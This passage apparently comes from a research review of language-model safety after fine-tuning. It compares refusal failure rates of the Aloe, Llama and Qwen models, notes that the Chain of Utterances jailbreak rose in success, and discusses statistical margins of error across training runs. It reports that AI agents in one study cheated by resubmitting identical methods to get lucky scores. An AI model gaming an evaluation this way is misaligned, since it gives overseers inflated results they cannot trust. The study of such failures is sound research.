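But the Aloe recipe wasn't quite the same at both sizes. In the merging step, Meta's assistant was weighted 0.6 and the medical version 0.5 at 8B, compared with 1 and 0.25 at 70B. Meta's model, which already had safety training, therefore made up about 55% of the smaller merged model and 80% of the larger one. This difference could explain some of the larger Aloe model's advantage.

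The Qwen models are a fairer test, because Alibaba's assistant made up only about 8% of the mixture at 7B and 12% at 72B. Compared with Alibaba's own training, the Aloe recipe lowered the failure rate by 2 percentage points at 7B, which is about 7% of failures, and by 6 points at 72B, which is about 43%. The recipe's effect still depends on model size, but less than it does in the Llama models.

The safety training may not have caused the increase at 8B either. Fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals, so the medical training may have weakened them more than the safety training could restore them. Half of the increase comes from a single attack, Chain of Utterances, whose success rate rose from 38% to 63%.

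Chen and colleagues had more success applying one recipe at two sizes. For each of the ten failures they studied, the method they selected on a small model also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is a nearly ninefold increase, so a method that works across a smaller increase might still behave differently over that range.

### Would a second training run give the same result?

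The 5-point increase in the small Aloe model could be partly due to chance, because the comparison uses only one finished model per recipe and size.

Two kinds of random error affect a comparison between recipes. One is the variation between training runs, with a standard deviation of *r* points. The other is the error from testing each finished model on a limited number of prompts, with a standard deviation of *s*. If the researcher trains *m* models with each recipe and compares the averages, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

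1.96 × √(2 × (*r*² + *s*²) / *m*)

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two recipes, tests each on about 2,800 prompts, and finds failure rates of around 17%. The testing error in each rate is then 0.7 points. If failure rates didn't vary at all between training runs of the same recipe, the margin of error on the difference between the recipes would be about 2 points. If they varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, it would be about 11 points. Five runs per recipe would cut that to 5 points, but more prompts would barely reduce it.

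The 4 points are invented, because the studies in this section don't estimate how much results vary when the same recipe is repeated. Chen and colleagues came closest by training a model three times, with different random seeds, for each of the human researchers' ideas, but they don't report how much the three results differed. They do report that when they repeated an entire search for methods, the results varied by more than the 6 to 9 points that separated different versions of the search. Each search tried about 150 methods, so this variation doesn't show how much the results of a single method would vary.

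They also acknowledge that choosing the best of about 150 results exaggerates its quality. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of 3 points, the winner would on average look about 8 points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

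Few studies repeat their training runs as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did, and significance tests that count only prompts don't measure how much results vary between runs. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the copies of Llama trained on public safety data. These show that the particular copies they trained were less safe, but not that another run with the same data would also produce a less safe model. It is more convincing that all nine combinations of dataset and method made Llama less safe, which would happen only once in 512 times if each were equally likely to help or harm.

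Larger gaps are also less likely to be due to chance. If scores varied by 4 points between training runs, chance could easily explain the 5-point difference between the small Aloe and Meta models, but not the 21-point difference between Aloe and Med42 at 70B.
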